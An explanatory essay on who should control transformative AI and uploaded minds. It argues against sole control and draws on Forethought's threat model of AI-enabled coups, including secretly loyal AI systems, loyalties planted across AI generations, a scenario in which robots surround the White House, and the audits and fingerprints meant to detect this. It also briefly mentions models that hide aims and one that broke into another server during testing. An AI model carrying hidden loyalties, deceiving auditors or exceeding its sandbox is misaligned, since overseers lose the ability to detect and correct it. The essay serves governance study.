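# Sharing control over transformative AI and uploaded minds by binding agreement

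## Transformative AI, uploaded minds and what it means to control them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An uploaded mind, or whole brain emulation, is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Controlling such a system means having the power to decide what it does, who may use it, and whether to copy it, change it or switch it off. Writers on AI governance disagree about who should have this power. One position is that nobody should hold it alone, and that it should rest on a binding agreement among everyone affected, including people not yet born.

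The position has three parts. First, sole control is unacceptable, meaning that no person, company, state or small group should hold control without needing anyone else's agreement. Second, shared control should be legally binding, so that a breach has legal consequences. Third, the agreement must cover both present and future persons, and future persons include uploaded minds and any later copies of them.

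Someone could accept some parts of this and reject the rest. A person who fears dictatorship might oppose sole control but trust informal checks more than a treaty. A treaty among all of today's governments would satisfy the first two parts but might give no rights to a person born in 2080.

Published proposals tend to address only part of this. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants humanity "as a whole" to decide whether to build AI that pursues its own goals, but the phrase leaves unclear whether people not yet born count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing head a group of countries that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. It aims to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early, which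 is a narrower goal than sharing control of it among everyone.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. His rough definition names the agricultural revolution beside the industrial one as the yardstick. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added three more detailed descriptions, any one of which is enough:

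- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI that could do, for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

The last description matters most for questions of power, because a system could meet it by letting someone watch an entire population, even if the system isn't generally intelligent.

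Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser later reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Forecasters often replace it with something they can measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour as two common substitutes. Nobody can confirm that a system meets a definition based on effects until those effects have occurred, so an agreement meant to apply beforehand needs some other trigger.

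Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, but definitions differ on how much ability it requires. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all such tasks at or above the level of top human experts and can also learn new skills. He also mentions a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Some people think AGI is already here, a confusion that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes to the number of competing definitions.

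Superintelligence means ability well beyond the human level across nearly every domain. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The campaign statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* uses a lower threshold, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under Genewein and colleagues' much stricter definition, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

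These differences would matter in a legal text. Aguirre compares his full AGI to the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts, which is about where Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for *super*intelligence. A ban on "AGI" would therefore apply at a much earlier stage under DeepMind's definition than under Aguirre's.

AI could also be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky imagines systems that lack many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Genewein and colleagues, drawing on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, consider the reverse possibility, that AGI turns out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Karnofsky thinks this unlikely, since a machine that could do any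 intellectual task would probably meet his test about jobs and wages.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Hindustan Times reports in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* that the order binds only the executive branch and does not change the statutory definition of AI, and that the President's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Until then, "super intelligence" in a federal document can mean any AI, including a program that sorts photographs.

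### Uploaded minds

An uploaded mind differs from a good imitation of a person in how it works inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, however it produces them. An emulation gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

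Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model's answer will most likely be made up. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it has none. For the same reason, a chatbot built from a dead relative's letters is not an uploaded mind, however closely it resembles the relative. The two might be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, so anyone who wanted to count uploaded persons would have to know how each system was made.

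No uploaded mind exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on the human brain as proof-of-concept, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human emulation within decades, but not in the next few years.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious and whether the original's personality would survive in it. The position examined here cannot avoid these questions entirely, because it counts uploaded minds among the people to whom those in control must answer, and so assumes that at least some uploaded minds would be persons.

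### Three things that "control" can mean

People who argue about the control of AI are often talking about different relationships, which are easy to confuse because "control" can mean any of them.

**Control of the AI** means that the system does what its operators want. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* calls the task of controlling an AI's behaviour and intentions the alignment problem. It says that nobody has solved this problem and that humanity currently knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. Suppose a company tests a model on a practice network and the model breaks into someone else's server instead. The company has lost control in this sense, even though it still owns the model, can sell access to it and can delete it.

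**Control through AI** is the power someone has over other people because an AI system obeys that person. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes his worry that in a world with only a handful of superintelligent systems, those systems would control the robot armies and the information people see. If all of them took orders from one head of government, that official could give a command that human soldiers would have refused and keep the public from hearing about it.

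*The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, warns that the United States, China or both may be building a cage for the rest of humanity. A reader objected that a superintelligence would not take orders from humans. The author agreed that failure to control the AI was the primary risk, but explained that the post was about the case in which the laboratories succeed. The exchange shows how easily people confuse the danger of losing control of an AI with the danger of what its operators could do with it. Better control of the AI reduces the first danger but increases the second, because it gives the operators more power to exercise through the AI.

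Aguirre describes a range of AI designs, from obedient AI, which does what its user asks, to sovereign AI, which follows its own goals and limits while acting in the common interest. Systems in between mostly obey but refuse to break the law or harm others. A would-be dictator could do the most with obedient AI. Nobody is in a position to command sovereign AI in this way, but nobody can overrule it either if its idea of the common interest is wrong.

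Aguirre doubts that obedient superintelligence is possible, and expects that people who build a superintelligence will end up handing power to it. If he is right, no one could remain in sole control of a superintelligence. The worry about sole control would then apply mainly to weaker systems, some of which could still be transformative.

**Control of an uploaded person** is the power held by the host, whoever runs the computer on which that person exists. Genewein and colleagues list what operators can do with digital minds in general: speed them up or slow them down, halt them for any length of time, move them between machines, and copy them exactly, memories included. They are writing about AI, but an uploaded mind would also be software, so the same should hold for it. If a company hosted the emulation of a woman called Ana, it could stop her for a year, and she would notice only that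 the date had jumped. It could also run a second Ana who remembers the same childhood and the same contract with the company. In the other two relationships, a person commands a machine or uses one to command other people. Here, the machine's operator controls the person's whole existence, and needs no army or advanced AI to do so.

### Compute, FLOP and AI chips

An AI system's abilities are hard to measure before it exists, and its effects are even harder to measure, so proposals to limit AI often limit its inputs. They usually limit compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train or run a system. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP *per second* measures its speed.

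Developers use compute in two ways. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it performs well, and inference runs the finished network. According to Aguirre's figures from March 2025, training a leading model takes 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. He estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match such a training run. Inference needs much less compute. Very roughly, 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second is enough for such a model to handle text as fast as a person does.

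AI chips are processors that specialise in this kind of arithmetic. If one chip performs 10^15 operations per second, it would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about twelve days. A large training run thus takes a large stock of hardware, and Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make it. Both facts make compute attractive as a basis for rules that others can verify.

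A threshold in FLOP has weaknesses all the same:

- **Precision.** A chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the numbers it handles and with its design. A rule has to say which kind of operation it counts; Aguirre suggests 16-bit arithmetic as the standard.
- **Better algorithms.** Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, and they cite one estimate of sixfold. At the lower rate, a system that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. A fixed limit would by then let through systems that it was meant to stop.
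- **Heavier inference.** Some models get better results by calculating for longer before they answer. OpenAI's o3 probably spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, by Aguirre's estimate, on puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. A cap on training alone does not touch this, and Aguirre proposes caps on both.

Spending and hardware are growing too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. With gains from better algorithms included, they estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty around every factor. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

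### Who decides now

A handful of companies, under the jurisdiction of a few governments, now decide what the most advanced AI systems do and who may use them. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Hindustan Times notes that the accord sets no penalties. Under the accord, the auditors assess safeguards, while the companies continue to decide what to build.

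Genewein and colleagues list several things such systems did in 2026. According to OpenAI's own reports, one system proved that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, and another found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user gain more control over a machine, and drafted fixes for them. AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

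Work at this level is still expensive, so for now few can afford it. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year if current trends hold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

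## How a few people could use AI to take and hold power

Someone who controls advanced AI might use it to overthrow a government. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to be in a position to try. The authors think it could happen even in an established democracy. They are describing AI much more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which could outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could run robots that can replace soldiers.

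Their argument doesn't assume that anyone has solved the alignment problem. Someone plotting to take power may also try it with AI that only appears to obey, and may succeed for a while before losing power to the AI.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The core of the argument has five steps:

1. To seize a state or keep hold of one, a ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going.
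2. Those people can refuse, and this limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI will become able to do their work, including the fighting.
4. Developers can make AI that obeys one person or a small group.
5. A very small group could therefore take over a state and run it without winning anyone else's support.

Recent history supports the claim about refusal. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented something worse. Refusal can also come after a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a coup in Ghana after which so much of society was dissatisfied that the country returned to a more democratic government.

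A coup has never needed most people's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters capture a radio station and some important buildings and announce that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers join the side they expect to win, which makes the announcement true. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if the rest object, provided the rest don't know how many of them object.

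Established democracies are protected because a plotter would find it hard to recruit even a tenth of the soldiers, who are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. With an automated force, a plotter might not have to recruit any soldiers. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of military AI systems to obey the plotter, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

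AI would make an even bigger difference after the coup. A government that could replace striking workers with AI would have little to fear from a strike. It could also replace its supporters, including the allies who helped it into office, and might then stay in power indefinitely.

How much work AI could take over depends on its cost. Forethought calculates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot would cost $18 an hour to operate, falling below $1 once factories produce them in large numbers. These are operating costs, though, and nobody has yet built a robot that can do everything a soldier does.

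### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

In this debate, an AI system is "loyal" to someone if it follows that person's wishes even when they conflict with the law or the public interest. The simplest way to get such a system is to ask for it openly. Forethought imagines a country that buys robots to replace its soldiers during a standoff with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and there is pressure to deploy them fast. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

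AI systems could be made loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup, because leaders like subordinates who do as they are told, and it is hard to write down when an AI should disobey a legitimate authority. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but that he couldn't be confident its wording rules out a robot army loyal to the president.

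A company executive has no such authority over an army and would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret. The AI would appear to serve its users while working for the executive. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Forethought described the deception as basic and easy to discover, and said that secretly doing the same to a prominent system would be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work and people would notice.

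If AI did the work of developing AI, an executive could order AI systems, rather than people, to make new systems loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, until some of these systems were used in government or the military. AI already does some software work that used to take teams of people, such as the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues describe. But even if AI did most of the development, the executive would have to fool or recruit any independent people who still reviewed the code and the training data. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all of it.

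Exclusive access means that a few people can use far better AI than anyone else. Fewer companies could remain at the frontier as costs rise, governments merge projects for security, or the first company to automate its research gains a lead. Access could also narrow within a company. Today many employees need the best models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, a chief executive could restrict the models to a small circle on security grounds and keep their full abilities from everyone else.

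### A worked example: Project Prometheus

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US government brings frontier AI development into a single project, called Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to worry that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders it done.

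Security tests find nothing because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect what Prometheus has built. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly obey Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand the order, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

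With human soldiers, the plan would have failed at that order. Reeves is a laboratory director with no place in the military chain of command, so troops would have had every reason to refuse when he told them to surround the White House. The plan might have failed even earlier, because dozens of research teams would have had to build the hidden loyalty for him, and any member could have told Congress or a newspaper.

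### The proposed countermeasures

Forethought wants AI companies to put rules against coups into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The rules would require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a laboratory's security or plant hidden loyalties in AI systems. Hidden loyalties need a separate rule because planting them may not be illegal. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through many officers who each control a small group of weapons, or require approval from several senior people, possibly with a court able to veto them.

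Telling AI to follow the law leaves open who decides what the law means. If military AI defers completely to a committee of judges, the judges can use it to stage a coup. AI could also be too obedient to the law. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law, and asked whether law-abiding AI would rule out breakaways that turn out well. Davidson agreed that a naive version might lock in too much, and said he hadn't thought much about how often lawbreaking has done good.

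Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that produced them. Companies would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal any later tampering, and would design their security to protect against their own chief executives. If one company is far ahead, however, its auditors may lack the tools to find what it has hidden.

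Using several suppliers helps with this. Two laboratories that train their systems separately can examine each other's models, and Davidson suggests that one company's AI might steer a military robot while another's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both AIs. But buying robots from several manufacturers isn't enough if those manufacturers all used the same laboratory's AI to design them.

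Forethought would share access as well, but how widely depends on how dangerous the ability is:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider circle |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and AI safety institutes |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments, among others |

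A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many people who would seize power if given the chance won't work for years to create one. The second point is more convincing, because Forethought concedes in a later article on government AI that companies are badly placed to police what governments do with their systems, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep data about it.

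### Does a four-month lead give anyone exclusive access?

An obvious objection is that rivals catch up. At the end of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of overall capability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points.

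Two models from April 2026 illustrate this. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the comparison is rough. Still, having GPT-5.5 while everyone else had only Kimi K2.6 would not enable anyone to conquer a country. If the gap stays this size, the objection looks sound.

The real gap is probably wider. Epoch compares models that developers have released or announced, but laboratories use new models internally for months before the public gets them. According to Forethought, a presidential order also gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. And a downloaded model is of limited use without chips to run it on. If one side can run a million copies of a model and the other can run a thousand copies of the same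 model, they don't have equal access to AI.

The lag between open and closed models also varies by skill, and hacking is one of the skills that matter most for a coup. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the lag in cyber skills has narrowed.

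AISI warns, however, that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint British and American test gives some reason to doubt that they will. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but, The Decoder reports, remained far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

If AI made research ten times faster at one company and its rivals couldn't match this, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as 40 months do now. Epoch's figure describes a period in which many developers are advancing at roughly similar rates, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of them became much faster than the rest.

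Whether four months would be enough for a coup depends on what the plotter still has to do. If the army is already mostly robots with common security flaws, someone with much better hacking tools might need only a short time to take over some and disable the rest. Building a secret robot army from nothing would take far longer at today's pace. Planting a hidden loyalty falls in between, since the loyalty can outlast the lead that made it possible. But rivals' tools would keep improving, and Davidson notes that someone could discover a new test for hidden loyalties five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model.

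A head of state who openly demands loyal military AI doesn't need better AI than the opposition, which could have equally good models and still be unable to install them on the government's robots. Davidson told AXRP that this route could work by itself, but that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough. He expects that someone with exclusive access would mainly use it to work out how to get loyal systems into the government and the army. On present evidence, open models are a fair answer to the fear that one company's better AI could by itself overthrow a state, as long as the gap between open models and the best closed ones stays small, but they don't prevent a head of state from using loyal military robots to seize power.

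### Physical force is slow to automate

Robots, factories and weapons take time to build, and armies buy cautiously. Davidson himself thinks it is unrealistic to imagine robot soldiers taking orders from a single AI, because a real automated army would contain hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. One company might find it too hard to gain secret control of them all, particularly with contractors reviewing the designs and the military already on guard against foreign spies.

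This is a serious obstacle to a company coup. It matters less for a head of state, who can give orders through official channels and only needs enough automated force to make resistance look hopeless. Some ways of dismantling a democracy hardly need robots. Cheap AI labour could read everyone's messages or search for grounds to prosecute every opposition politician, work that once required thousands of willing officials.

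Slow automation also gives legislatures time to write rules, though this helps only if they write them. A Forethought article says that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could withdraw it at any time. The article also mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude was used in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in the conflict with Iran. In those roles AI assists a human force, whose members can still refuse orders.

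Davidson, when asked, put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, and called the number "very made up". He based it on a couple of the necessary steps being perhaps 40% likely each, then wondered whether it should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the government. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the risk seriously, because there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate a better one.

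### Fear of a coup as a reason to take power

A president who believes that a technology executive might seize power has a reason to take over the executive's company. A party that fears its opponents will misuse AI has a reason to put its own people in charge of the AI laboratories first. Either could sincerely describe the move as preventing a coup, even though it would cause the kind of concentration of power it was meant to prevent. Governments might also race harder against a foreign rival if they expected its leader to use AI to dominate other countries.

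Forethought argues that almost nobody can count on being the one who ends up in control, so everyone, including powerful people, should prefer rules that stop anyone from taking control. One practical test of a proposed safeguard is whether it also restrains the person proposing it. Putting a loyal minister in charge of every laboratory fails this test, while requiring that minister to share access with the opposition, the courts and outside auditors does better.

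The answer is weaker for someone who already has a good chance of winning. A head of state with a large lead in AI knows they are ahead, and may think the risk of being overthrown by someone else is greater than the risk of trying to take power first. Other powerful people would then have to stop the leader while they still controlled something the leader needed.

Forethought advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary, and would rather spread decisions among companies, branches of government and perhaps several countries. But Davidson told AXRP that a single project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the situation at the time, because existing checks were so poor. He thought several regulated projects would probably be even safer.

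## Why sole control is rejected even when the controller means well

Suppose Marta, the head of an AI company, has a superintelligence that does whatever she tells it. She built it lawfully, without a coup or a hidden loyalty, and she sincerely promises to use it for everyone's benefit. She cures diseases, pays every person on Earth an income and never punishes a critic. But nobody can overrule her or take the system away from her.

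*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI itself. If sole control is unacceptable in itself, it must be unacceptable even when the controller means well. There are four main arguments for this: the controller could make their choices permanent, could be mistaken about what is good, can't be challenged by the people under them, and would give up very little by sharing control. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

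### Permanence

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would allow an institution to pursue the same values for at least millions of years. The argument has three premises:

- Computers can preserve detailed values without loss.
- AI systems can go on acting on those values faithfully.
- An institution with unrivalled military and economic power can stop anyone else from disrupting it.

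Writing preserves values poorly. People still read the Bible, but they can't ask its writers what they would think of a new technology. A stored AI or an uploaded mind could answer such questions. Spare copies would protect it against damage. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

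It is hard to guarantee that an AI will act faithfully, because its values may change as it learns about the world. One proposal is to reset systems often to a state that the institution has already tested. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the facts and take a majority vote. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares having an AI enforce a constitution with conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and treating their views as decisive.

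Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Other regimes have fallen to revolts, or changed course when a leader died or a new technology spread. A worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies, and one that relied on AI would need no human soldiers or officials who might turn against it. It could also afford to watch everyone with AI. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, and the price was expected to fall. An end to ageing might matter less than one would guess, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

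All this concerns what would be feasible. The paper presents the premises about preservation and disruption as solid and the one about faithful action as less certain, because not every way in which an AI's values might drift can be ruled out. It also acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't later change. Marta might not want to build one either.

Permanence isn't always bad, either. People might want to fix some basic human rights for good, or build institutions that only democratic voting or moral reflection can change. So the power to make things permanent is a reason to reject Marta's sole control only if she might make the wrong things permanent.

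### Moral error

Nobody understands right and wrong reliably enough to settle moral questions for everyone forever. Suppose Marta has sole control and faces ten independent moral questions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. Her chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In most societies, people eventually notice some of a ruler's mistakes and replace the ruler or the policy, but under Marta they can't correct the mistakes they notice.

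Some mistakes are hard to see at the time. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that the first laws against cruelty to animals struck many people as silly. They think people could dismiss the suffering of digital minds in a similar way, since nobody knows how sophisticated an artificial agent must be before it can suffer. If a well-meaning sole controller wrongly decided that their AI systems felt nothing, they could make billions of them suffer at once.

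A careful Marta, knowing she could be wrong, could consult Bostrom's "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets influence in proportion to how likely it is to be true, or she could tell her AI to keep difficult questions open. These are good precautions, but Marta would still choose the theories and their weights, and she could end the exercise whenever she liked. She might also stop doubting herself. Forethought expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs, so a religious zealot, for example, could choose to become unshakeably certain. If Marta did that, her earlier open-mindedness would no longer protect anyone.

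This argument works better against permanence than against sole control. Large groups make moral mistakes too, and an agreement among billions of people could lock one in. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that most people might reach similar moral views if they thought for long enough. It would then matter less who did the thinking, as long as someone kept at it and could still act on the result.

### Living under an unchecked will

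The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to Marta's position even if she never makes a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an old idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has reason to watch his moods and keep him pleased.

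By Pettit's definition, everyone on Earth is in this position towards Marta. A journalist who wants to criticise her can expect no harm, but only because Marta is tolerant. No court could protect the journalist if Marta changed her mind. People have already lost freedom, so this argument doesn't depend on predicting what Marta will do.

A related complaint is about consent. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk when somebody builds a superintelligence, although nobody asked her. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. Marta could provide that compensation without giving up any control, but a defender of non-domination would want the girl to have some way of challenging the decision.

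Marta could try to fix this by holding a referendum on her rule. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that advanced AI might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and if so, a "yes" vote would show little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. If Marta controls the only superintelligence, she also controls the best adviser. People could give her meaningful consent only if somebody else had AI good enough to check what hers told them, and in that case she would no longer be far ahead of everyone.

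If Marta really never interferes, someone who cares only about how their life turns out may say they lose nothing, and Pettit's definition alone won't change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues raise the harder problem that human participation in politics might come to seem "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. A person could still value having a say, but would have to accept worse hospitals or more poverty in exchange.

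Sharing control doesn't automatically end domination. If a hundred governments ran the superintelligence by majority vote, fifty-one of them could do as they liked to the other forty-nine. The minority would need rights that the majority couldn't vote away.

### When generosity is cheap

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that superintelligence could make the world so rich that a tiny fraction of its wealth would satisfy a great many people. They ask how big the economy would have to be for 5% of it to pay everyone $40,000 a year:

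1. There were about 7.6 billion people in 2018, so the payments would come to about $304 trillion a year.
2. If $304 trillion is 5% of the world economy, the whole economy is about $6,080 trillion.
3. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. The economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings.

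At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson argues that once brain emulations can think as well as people do, the economy might double every year or even every month. At those rates, six doublings would take between six months and six years. This calculation covers only the cash payments in the example, which also includes futuristic healthcare and entertainment for everyone.

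Suppose, as economists often do, that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their well-being. Someone whose income rises from $1,000 to $40,000 gains more than five doublings. If Marta owned the entire economy and gave up 5% of it to raise the incomes of billions of people this much, she would lose about a fourteenth of one doubling. Each recipient would gain about seventy times as much well-being as she lost.

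On this view, power also has diminishing returns. Most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. So before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, nearly everyone has a selfish reason to agree that the winner must leave others in charge of their own lives.

But all these terms are compatible with sole control. Bostrom and colleagues say in a footnote that a generous future could come from many actors with different values, or from a single, extremely powerful actor who was generous. Marta is generous, but sharing control protects everyone else in case a controller turns out not to be. Suppose any given controller has a 5% chance of being completely selfish. With Marta alone in charge, there is a 5% chance that everyone else gets nothing. If ten people each own a tenth of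 the economy, any one of them could fund the payments by giving up half their share. If their characters were independent, the chance that all ten were selfish would be about one in ten trillion. The real risk would be much higher, because ten people who had all won the same ruthless competition might well have similar characters.

Wealth also doesn't settle disputes that aren't about cost. If some people want to create new digital minds and others think it's wrong to create them at all, they can't both get their way, however rich the world becomes.

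### The case for one controller

Someone could accept everything said so far and still prefer Marta to the realistic alternatives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer to leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with it, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage".

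A controller who is far ahead has time to be careful. If Marta's nearest rival is two years behind, she can spend a year testing her system and still be first, but if the rival is only a month behind, every week of testing risks her lead. Even Aguirre, who opposes building AGI, writes in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that people could still stop AGI from running away into superintelligence if it were relatively centralised and its controllers felt no pressure to race.

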